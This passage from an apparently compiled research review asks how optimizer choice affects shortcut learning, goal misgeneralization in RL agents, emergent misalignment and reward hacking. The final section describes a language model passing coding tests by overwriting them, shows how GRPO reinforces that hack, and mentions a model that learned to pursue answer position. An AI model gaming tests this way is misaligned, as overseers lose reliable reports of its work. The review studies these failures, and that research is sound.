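where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two large clusters each hold 45% of the examples and two small ones each hold 5%. If $V=0.5$, the weights are 0.47 for a large cluster and 0.09 for a small one. If $V=0.01$, they are 0.98 and 0.83. So the shortcut dominates only when the examples within each cluster are fairly spread out, as they are in real photos.

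The formula describes the minimum of the loss, and a linear model on such data has only one. Any optimizer that converges will reach it, so SGD, Adam and Muon would all end with the same preference. This is the strongest theoretical case against the optimizer's importance, but it doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose losses have many minima.

Lim and colleagues also proved that as the penalty on $f^2$ grows, the cross-entropy solution approaches the squared-error one. The penalty can therefore reduce the part of the preference that comes from maximizing margins, but not the part that comes from the makeup of the data.

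The share of exceptions also affects how long training must last. From the growth rate of the XOR weights in their single-neuron model, here called $R$, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived when the XOR rule overtakes the shortcut:

$$\tau = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{R}, \qquad \gamma=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the mismatched share, $w_0$ is the size of the XOR weights when the shortcut stops growing, and $\tau$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. With $w_0=0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.05, the XOR rule overtakes the shortcut after about 370 steps if 5% of the examples are mismatched, and after about 1,180 steps if 1% are. With the same optimizer, a run that stopped at 500 steps would therefore end with the XOR rule ahead at 5% and the shortcut ahead at 1%.

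### The learning rate

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks until they classified every training image correctly, then tested them on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The table shows how much accuracy on those images varied when the researchers changed one setting of a ResNet-18 at a time. In one dataset, the shortcut is a digit's color. In the other, each image combines an object with a handwritten digit, and the digit is the shortcut.

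| Setting varied | Colored digits | Objects with digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 25.9–46.4% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 26.0–46.2% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Neighborhood size in adaptive SAM | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% |

Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable. Adaptive SAM, a variant that takes the scale of the weights into account, did about as well on the colored digits but much worse on the objects. Momentum, batch size and learning rate all affect the size or noisiness of the steps, so those three rows may partly reflect the same effect.

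The benefit also appeared with Adam, AdamW and PSGD, another optimizer that rescales gradients. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the network. On the colored digits, a small fully connected network gained only about three points across the range of learning rates, while a ResNet-50 gained about 31. For a vision transformer fine-tuned with AdamW on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

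The learning rates for the ResNet-18 started at 0.001, the rate Vasudeva and colleagues used for SGD. This adds to the doubt about how much of Adam's advantage there came from the update rule.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. A high learning rate makes a network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. Suppose 2.5% of the images are mismatched, and the network scores +1 on matching images and −1 on mismatched ones, with positive scores being correct. Under the logistic loss, an example's influence on the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-yf)$, as in the earlier SAM example, so the mismatched images have 6.5% of the total influence. If the scores grow to +5 and −5, their share rises to 79%. The next updates then mainly weaken the network's reliance on the shortcut. At a low learning rate, the network may instead keep the shortcut and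 memorize the exceptions.

In support of this, final accuracy correlated closely with the largest share of the loss that mismatched images reached during training, though this correlation doesn't establish the mechanism. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, using a high learning rate for just the first 1,000 or so steps produced almost the full gain in accuracy, which suggests that the effect arises early.

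Puli and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Adam and cross-entropy, where varying the learning rate and weight decay changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They suggested that large values keep training from maximizing margins, which leaves examples where the shortcut matches the label with losses similar to those where it doesn't. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on two digit datasets and found the reverse, with the ratio of the two losses closer to one at *low* learning rates. The learning rate's effect on shortcuts is therefore better established than any explanation of it.

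### Freezing the weights on irrelevant inputs

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared optimizers before and after restricting which weights could change. They trained networks with 3,124 inputs and one hidden layer of 256 neurons on 8,192 examples. In one task, the only useful inputs were 80 noisy measurements of ten signs, each +1 or −1. Another 320 inputs encoded patterns unrelated to the label, and the remaining 2,724 were random noise.

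The label came from a weighted vote among single signs and products of two, three or four signs. In the hardest stage, which made up half of the examples, the simpler terms nearly canceled and the label equaled the product of four signs. The researchers tried 20 optimizer configurations, including SGD with momentum, Adam, Muon, Shampoo and many variants. All 20 scored between 49.86% and 50.53% on this stage, where guessing scores 50%.

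The researchers then froze the first-layer weights attached to irrelevant inputs at their random starting values. The noise still entered the network, but training couldn't change how the first layer responded to it. Each accuracy in the table is an average over three seeds, and they chose a learning rate separately for each kind of training.

| Condition | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
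| All weights free | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| All weights free, irrelevant inputs set to zero in the test only | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Weights on irrelevant inputs frozen | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Irrelevant inputs set to zero in training and test | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

Freezing weights improved results for all three optimizers by 18 to 20 points, far more than any switch among the 20 configurations. A natural explanation is that an unrestricted network can fit the training examples by memorizing their noise, so training does little to make it learn the rule. Removing the noise only after training didn't help, so noise at test time wasn't the main obstacle. Freezing only the weights on the unrelated patterns, or only those on the random noise, didn't help either.

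However, freezing also cut the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250. Freezing that many weights might reduce memorization whichever ones were chosen, and Zhang and Liu had no control with the same number of trainable weights. They also knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had created them. A developer working with photos can't list the irrelevant pixels in advance, since a pixel that shows background in one photo may show the animal in the next. The task also had no shortcut, so the result is about learning a difficult rule amid noise. And freezing or removing inputs doesn't work on every task. In another task with weaker signals and fewer hard examples, removing every irrelevant and misleading input left the hardest stage at 51% to 52%.

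The result on rare examples bears more directly on the argument for Muon. Three kinds of examples made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and each kind's label was the product of its own pair of signs. On the rarest kind, Muon scored 67.6%, SGD with momentum 55.6% and Adam 56.0%. After the researchers froze the weights on the random noise, Muon scored 84.4%, SGD 84.9% and Adam 88.6%. Muon's lead over SGD fell from 12.0 points to −0.5, shrinking by at least 12 points in each of the three seeds. Muon's advantage evidently depended on the network being free to adapt to noise.

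A third task did contain a shortcut. The label was the majority vote of 17 weak signs, and one stronger cue matched the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. On test examples where the cue was wrong, SGD with momentum got 35.7% right, Adam 38.3% and Muon 24.7%. All three scored about 80% overall when trained without the cue, so the networks could learn the vote. Muon did worst, even though we might have expected it to resist a single strong cue best because it evens out strong and weak patterns.

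The rare-case data also included a misleading cue, which matched the label in only 65% of training examples. When the cue was wrong, Muon scored 83.4%, compared with 81.7% for SGD and 72.3% for Adam. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the weaker cue may not explain the reversal. But Muon relied least on the shortcut in this task and most in the other, so a fixed ranking of optimizers by shortcut reliance is implausible.

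### Where the optimizer still made a difference

Zhang and Liu also compared the optimizers on parity tasks without shortcuts or irrelevant inputs. The label is the product of $k$ signs, and the network sees a noisy measurement of each. If even one sign is missing, the others give no information about the label, so the network can't begin with a simpler rule that partly works. Up to $k=8$, all three optimizers scored above 97%. From $k=13$ on, all three were at chance, although an ideal predictor would still have scored above 90%. They differed clearly only in between:

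| Number of signs | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon | Ideal predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 92.0% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 99.7% |

With 11 signs, the three optimizers had nearly equal training accuracy, between 78.6% and 79.6%, so SGD didn't lead simply because it fit the training data better. SGD also beat Adam in every seed for these three sizes. Muon's last place is less certain. From 7 to 12 signs, it always did best at the lowest learning rate the researchers tried, so a lower one might have worked better. When they tried lower learning rates for SGD, its validation accuracy with 10 signs rose from 81.5% to 85.4%.

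In this experiment, the optimizer mattered only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. It mattered over a similarly limited range in the earlier example with one strong feature and several weak ones. A comparison on a single task can easily miss such a range, or fall within it and make the optimizer seem more important than it usually is.

Training length can also reverse a ranking of optimizers. Zhang and Liu trained a small and a larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10. After 10 epochs, Muon led SGD with momentum on validation accuracy by 12 points on the small network and 15 on the larger one. After 200 epochs, SGD was ahead on both. They ran each configuration only once, at a fixed learning rate, and measured ordinary accuracy.

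### Fine-tuning language models

All of this evidence comes from classifiers. A related question for language models is whether training settings affect emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping that some schedule would produce a model that fitted the advice equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere.

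Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for harmlessness. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score than the other. The largest score difference in such a pair was 16 to 17 points on a standard set of 24 questions. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics, so most of the apparent difference was probably noise from the small set. Training loss predicted a model's behavior much better than the schedule did. Models that fitted the harmful advice more closely generally behaved worse elsewhere.

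This result bears on optimizers only indirectly, because the researchers varied schedules, not update rules. They also used one model and one dataset, and trained only with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. Using LoRA may have reduced the differences between schedules. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that fine-tuning with Muon damages Adam-pretrained models, and that LoRA narrows the gap between the two optimizers. They attribute this to LoRA's weaker updates, which disturb less of what the model learned in pretraining. As with the frozen noise weights, limiting what training could change reduced the difference between optimizers.

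Small details of the data can have large effects on emergent misalignment too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but traces most of this effect to differences in response length. After evening out the lengths while keeping the content, the researchers could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Anyone comparing optimizers on such data could mistake an effect of response length for a change in the model's values.

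### Why a conditional effect still counts

Someone who thinks the optimizer matters can accept nearly all of these findings. Muon led on rare cases under ordinary training and lost that lead when the researchers froze the noise weights. Developers don't normally freeze such weights and usually couldn't identify them. Zhang and Liu note that their result is compatible with the idea that Muon helps by balancing patterns. For example, balancing might help only when noise competes with a rare pattern for the network's capacity, which is probably common in practice.

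Whether one choice matters more than another also depends on how far each varies. For the colored digits, the learning rates in the table span a factor of 150. A developer tuning for validation accuracy would normally consider a much narrower range, and the effect within that range could be smaller than the effect of switching optimizers. The learning rate is also part of the optimizer's update, so its importance isn't evidence that optimization is unimportant.

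An earlier experiment that Zhang and Liu report shows how hard it can be to separate the optimizer's effect from those of other training choices. On a task with eight classes, at a shared learning rate of 0.05, AdamW scored 44.7% and SGD with momentum scored 96.9%. Freezing the weights on the noise raised the scores to 95.1% and 98.2%, which reduced the gap from 52 points to 3. But 0.05 is 50 times AdamW's usual default, so a lower learning rate might have closed much of the gap without any freezing. The experiment didn't test that, and it used only one seed.

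## Whether a bias toward features becomes a bias toward goals

Nearly all optimizer comparisons so far have measured which features a classifier uses. The first disagreement about how much the optimizer matters is over whether these results are evidence about agents. One view is that an agent has to recognize its target by some feature, so an optimizer that favors a feature also favors the goals that depend on it. Another is that too much happens between an agent's features and its behavior for classifier results to predict its goal.

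A direct test would be to train otherwise identical agents with different optimizers and observe which goal each agent pursues when the candidate goals require different actions. A literature search found no such experiment on reinforcement learning agents. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closest, comparing Muon with AdamW for training language-model agents on simulated household tasks. It measured how often the agents completed the tasks, which doesn't reveal their goals, because an agent with a misgeneralized goal can complete every training task. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from small agents in video games and mazes.

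### CoinRun and the mazes

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The variety was meant to stop the agents from memorizing routes. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure to separate competence from the goal. An agent failed in capability if it died or got stuck, which they measured on levels like those in training. It misgeneralized its goal if it reached the end of a test level without the coin. Because an agent can touch a coin by accident, they also estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible one. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of a level missed it somewhat less often than they would be expected to miss an invisible coin, so the coin influenced them slightly.

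The researchers then trained more agents with the coin in a random place on some of the training levels. When just 2% of the levels were like this, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. These improvements didn't require a change of optimizer. Every agent in the paper was trained with Adam, so the results can't show whether another optimizer would have produced coin-seeking agents from the original levels.

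Two maze tasks gave similar results. In one, a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on location when the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

The other maze task is closer to the cow-and-camel problem, because the goal is ambiguous between two visible features of the same object. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way. If the designer wanted the agent to reach the line, it had learned the wrong goal.

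### The same training, different goals

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the test that had shown that preference for yellow. The agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which the red line vanished about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have sometimes chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

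The researchers built a simpler maze of five by five squares with pure colors and no dead ends. This cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They measured capability by episode length. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. Agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to a visible one, so the researchers counted reaching one object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference.

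The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed. Most then strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents went to the line and others to the gem, while mostly staying competent.

The agent's apparent preference for shape may come from an arbitrary choice of color channel. Screens encode yellow as red plus green, and the agent receives the red, green and blue channels as separate grids of numbers. It can find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel can see both objects, and probably picks the line because the shape is familiar.

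A second group of 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, supports this. They split roughly evenly between red and green lines, and each agent's choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. But the explanation is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line shows up in only one channel, so these agents should have had no channel to choose, yet they too split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

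They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and looked for unusual behavior. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers searched through 22 measurements per agent, so it isn't surprising that they found something odd. But each measurement covers 1,000 levels, so such a strong preference is a real property of that agent rather than noise in the test. It apparently arose by chance from the starting weights and the training levels, which the seed determines.

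This means that comparing one run per optimizer can't show whether the optimizer affects an agent's goal. Suppose half of all agents end up preferring red and half green, whichever optimizer trained them. A researcher who trains one agent with SGD and one with Adam will then find different preferences half the time, and the difference will look like an effect of the optimizer. Testing the two agents on more levels doesn't help, because it only measures the same two agents more precisely. If Adam raised the share that prefers green from 50% to 70%, a single pair would show a difference in the right direction 35% of the time, in the wrong direction 15% of the time, and no difference half the time. Rare goals are even harder to study, because with ten agents per optimizer, the chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 1 in 512 agents is about 2% for each optimizer.

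### Changing the training levels

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests fixing the data instead of the optimizer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how well this approach can work. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing the proxy goal, as in a maze where the cheese isn't in its usual corner.

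Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the total reward on each level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops short of the best possible average reward, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can therefore end with the proxy-seeking agent. Whether it does depends on the biases of the network and the training method, so the choice of optimizer could matter.

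The remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between the reward it gets and the best possible reward on that level. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, so training does little to change its behavior. But its regret on those rare mazes is 1, and if the training program selects them often enough to make up half of training, the same agent averages only 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward under any later mix of the same levels.

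Existing methods only approximate this. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly, and a more advanced one also makes small random edits to those levels. The researchers compared both with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, using three tasks. In the first, cheese usually lay in a corner; in the second, it usually lay on a dish; and the third used keys and chests. Ordinary training produced the intended goal only once about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method produced the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower percentages.

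The weak point is estimating regret, because the best possible reward is usually unknown. When the researchers supplied the exact value, the more advanced method worked in all three tasks at every positive share they tried, down to 0.001%. When they estimated the value from the agent's best attempts, the method did worse than ordinary training in the key task. Each condition had only three to eight seeds. The approach also requires a correct reward on the rare levels and some way of finding or creating them.

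To match regret-based training in the corner task, a new optimizer would have to let agents learn the intended goal from a tenth as many distinguishing levels, which no optimizer has been shown to do.

### Why a feature bias might carry over

A policy can pursue only what its network can distinguish. To go to the coin, it has to compute something from the pixels that depends on the coin's position. If training makes the network sensitive to the wall at the end of the level long before it becomes sensitive to the coin, the policy can first learn to earn reward by going to the end. Once this earns nearly all the available reward, little gradient remains for learning about the coin. A shortcut held back the intended rule in the XOR model in the same way.

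Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or features that the model's biases favor, and they conclude that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on those biases. In a 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, two participants of a summer school suggest that simpler goals need fewer of a network's weights to have particular values, so more settings of the weights produce them and training is more likely to find one. That argument doesn't depend on the choice of optimizer. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The optimizer would matter under that explanation, because networks trained with SGD and Muon learn things in different orders.

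The best evidence that a bias toward features carries over to goals comes from Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of the agents further with a different object. Afterward, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

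Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent, so a single score for each object could predict with about 90% accuracy which object of a new pair the agent would reach more often. Agents tended to go to objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than color. They often kept their preferences from the first stage through the second.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has its own learning speed, which they call its saliency. In a simplified version, where features don't get confused with one another and all values start at zero, training on one goal gives another object the value

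$$v(\text{object}) = v^{*}\;\frac{\sum_{\text{shared features}} s_i^2}{\sum_{\text{goal's features}} s_i^2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the saliency of feature $i$, and $v^{*}$ is the goal's value at the end of training. Suppose shapes have a saliency of 2, colors have a saliency of 1, and $v^{*}=5$. After the agent trains on a red cross, a blue cross has value 4 and a red ring has value 1. When the agent reaches one of the two, the model predicts a 95% chance that it is the blue cross. If the saliencies were equal, both objects would have value 2.5 and the agent would be equally likely to reach either.

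This expresses mathematically the claim that a bias toward features carries over into a bias toward goals. Optimizers differ in how fast they learn strong features relative to weak ones. If an optimizer changed the saliencies, it would change which objects the agent pursues, even though every version of the agent reaches the red cross in training.

The same model shows how an early goal can persist. The table continues the example with a second stage, where the goal is a red ring. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape.

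| Feature | Red cross only | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

Red already has some value when the second stage starts, so the ring needs less value to bring the total to 5. Nothing in that stage lowers the value of the cross. The agent still favors a blue cross over a blue ring, although its most recent training rewarded only rings. Brown and Young observed each of these effects in real agents.

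Their full model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the choices of agents with two. However, a variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. Each agent also had only one seed, so a surprising result for one sequence of goals could be luck, though this matters less for patterns across a hundred agents. All the agents used the same network design and training algorithm, so nobody knows whether a different optimizer would change the saliencies.

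Agents here favored shape over color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found in their maze. One likely reason is that objects in the newer mazes were 16 pixels wide, whereas those in the older ones could shrink to a few pixels, too few to show much of a shape. A feature's saliency therefore depends on how the environment presents it, and an optimizer that leads to the intended goal in one maze might not do so in another.

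In language models too, a feature that predicts the reward can turn into something like a goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward always matched the correct answer, but the model learned to pursue the position instead.

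### Why it might not

Unlike a classifier's training data, which stay the same whatever the network learns, an agent's data depend on what it does. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) makes this point about language models trained with online reinforcement learning. Because the examples come from the latest version of the model, the paper argues, the data and the effective loss landscape change with it, and conclusions about optimizers from supervised training may not carry over.

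An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how strong this feedback can be. An agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first it chopped so poorly that trees stayed plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

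With a faster optimizer, the agent would presumably cause the deforestation sooner. It might also learn restraint sooner, or it might get stuck. Either way, the effect would come from the optimizer's speed, and a classifier experiment on features would not predict it. This counts against the idea that feature biases carry over to goals, but the optimizer could still be important. Two optimizers with identical feature biases could produce agents with different goals because one agent reached a new part of the environment earlier.

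Exploration also complicates the matter, because an agent must sometimes reach a coin to learn that coins are worth reaching. In CoinRun, an agent that never touches the misplaced coin in a level learns nothing about the coin's value from that level, even if its network represents the coin clearly. By contrast, a mismatched photo contributes to a classifier's loss every time it appears in training.

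An agent's value estimates and its actions can also depend on different features. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates rose near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall, where the estimates were highest. Instead, it went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had evidently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

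So two parts of one agent learned different proxies, even though they shared most of their network and were trained by the same optimizer on the same levels. Even if we had known that the optimizer favors the wall as a feature, we could not have predicted from that which way the agent would go.

One feature can also serve several goals. In another task from Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, although the intended goal was to collect them only while there were monsters. Both the intended goal and the learned one require the network to recognize shields, apples and monsters. They differ in how the network combines these features, so a bias toward one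 feature can't easily explain the outcome. Training on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 fixed the problem.

Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests task is similar. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys and was then tested with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use only half of them. Keys aren't easier to see than chests. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys because chances to collect them come up more often than rewards do.

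So an optimizer's feature bias could well affect which goal an agent learns when it has to choose between two visible cues, such as the red line and the yellow gem, because that problem is close to classification. The classifier results provide very little evidence about cases where the candidate goals use the same features under different conditions, or where one goal is a step toward the other.

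### Goals in behavior and goals in the network

All these experiments infer the agent's goal from its behavior, so the inferred goal can depend on the test. An agent that used the green channel would seem to care about shape when choosing between a green line and a yellow gem, but about color when choosing between a red line and a green line. Both descriptions would miss that its network detects the green channel.

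Langosco and colleagues tested their formal definition of goal-directed behavior, which compares goal-seeking agents with fixed policies, on artificial paths through a grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-seeking agent, compared with about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The method could therefore distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from a loss of competence in these examples. But it needs a list of all the goals an agent might have, which is easy to write for a small grid and very hard for a realistic environment.

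A goal may also have a recognizable representation inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that 11 of the 128 channels (internal maps of the maze) about halfway through one network tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze, the agent's behavior changed if the cheese was in a different place in that maze. The network pursued several goals depending on the context, so a representation of the cheese didn't mean that the agent would always go to it.

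In classifiers, changing the optimizer often altered what a network represented much more than what it used, and the same could be true of agents. An agent trained with Muon might represent the cheese's location more clearly than one trained with Adam and still go to the corner. To find out whether an agent uses that information, researchers would have to move the cheese and watch where the agent goes, then alter the channels that track the cheese and check whether the agent's path changes.

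## What optimizer studies in language-model reinforcement learning say about reward hacking

The game and maze experiments used correct rewards. With a hackable reward, training itself can favor the wrong behavior. It is an open question whether the optimizer affects how soon a model finds a hack and how quickly the hack spreads. Several groups compared optimizers for language-model reinforcement learning in 2026, but almost all of them measured task performance. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of hacking rates under SGD, Adam and Muon. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of SAM and a close relative of it.

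### How training reinforces a hack

Suppose a language model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage.

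If seven of eight attempts fail honestly and the eighth passes by overwriting the tests, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The hack's advantage is about 2.65, and each honest attempt's is about −0.38. The update makes every step of the hacking attempt more likely, including any reasoning that led to the hack. A correct solution would get the same advantage if it were the only attempt to pass.

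How often the model solves problems properly also matters. If one of the other seven attempts had been a proper solution, that solution and the hack would each have an advantage of 1.73, and training would reinforce both equally. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight hack, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A hack that the model tries once in 1,000 attempts appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight, so the start of hacking depends heavily on luck.

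After this calculation, the optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights. SGD's step shrinks with the gradient, while Adam's depends on how the gradient compares with the same weight's recent ones. Suppose a weight's gradient has been almost zero for thousands of steps when a hack produces a single gradient $g$. With Adam's default settings, the averaged gradient is then $0.1g$ and the denominator about $0.032|g|$, so the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small $g$ is (as long as it is well above $\epsilon$). But if the weight's gradients are usually ten times as large as $g$, the hack moves it by only 0.01 times the learning rate. Adam could therefore amplify a rare hack that works through weights whose gradients are usually near zero and barely reinforce one that works through weights with large gradients, whereas SGD would respond to both in the same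 way.

### SGD against AdamW

SGD works poorly for pretraining large language models, so its success in reinforcement learning was surprising. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained three models on math problems with GRPO. The table shows the models' average scores on six math and science benchmarks at two limits on answer length.

| Model | AdamW, 3K tokens | SGD, 3K tokens | AdamW, 8K tokens | SGD, 8K tokens |
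| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 29.6 |

SGD beat AdamW by 8.7 percentage points in first-attempt success on coding problems. In a longer run on puzzle-like tasks that grew harder as the model improved, it trailed by 0.6 to 1.5 points. These differences are mostly too small to rank the optimizers. Two of the six benchmarks come from a contest with 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers also tried five learning rates for SGD but only one for AdamW. The results still show that Adam's rescaling isn't necessary for this kind of training.

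Two measurements suggest why. The denominators Adam computes varied about 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, so dividing by them did little that a single learning rate couldn't do. Each new gradient was also almost unrelated in direction to the running average of earlier ones (a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning), so momentum had almost nothing consistent to accumulate.

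On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%. The average effective rank of the changes was 88 for AdamW and 26 for SGD. Part of the difference between the optimizers comes from rounding. The models store weights to only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values that can be stored are about 0.00012 apart, so a smaller change can be lost. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that rounding erases many tiny updates under SGD, and that Adam makes these updates large enough to change the stored weights.

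### Muon in agent training

The results for Muon range from large gains to total failure. Ruan and colleagues, in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on simulated household tasks. In one set of runs with the smallest model, success late in training rose from 29.0% with AdamW to 54.6% with Muon at the higher of two learning rates. The gap nearly closed on the largest model once they tuned AdamW:

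| Optimizer and learning rate (3B model) | Late success | Average success over training | First check at 75% success or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW, 0.000001 | 94.5% | 79.2% | step 65 |
| AdamW, 0.000003 | 94.0% | 85.3% | step 40 |
| Muon, 0.00001 | 93.0% | 80.4% | step 60 |
| Muon, 0.00003 | 93.6% | 85.6% | step 30 |

Step size explains much of Muon's lead elsewhere. At the higher learning rate, Muon's updates to the hidden weight matrices were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and when the researchers scaled them down to match, the gain in late success disappeared. But in tests with the smallest model, AdamW lost nearly all its success at five times its usual learning rate or more. Muon's advantage in these experiments may be that it stays stable with larger steps.

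Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, found no such stability. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on two sets of math problems with two reinforcement learning methods. In all eight combinations, accuracy stayed near zero with Muon, often below where the model had started, while AdamW improved it. They attribute Muon's failure to noise in the gradient. A reward for a whole answer gives little information about any particular word in it, so the gradient contains a few informative patterns and many weak, mostly random ones. Muon raises them all to the same strength.

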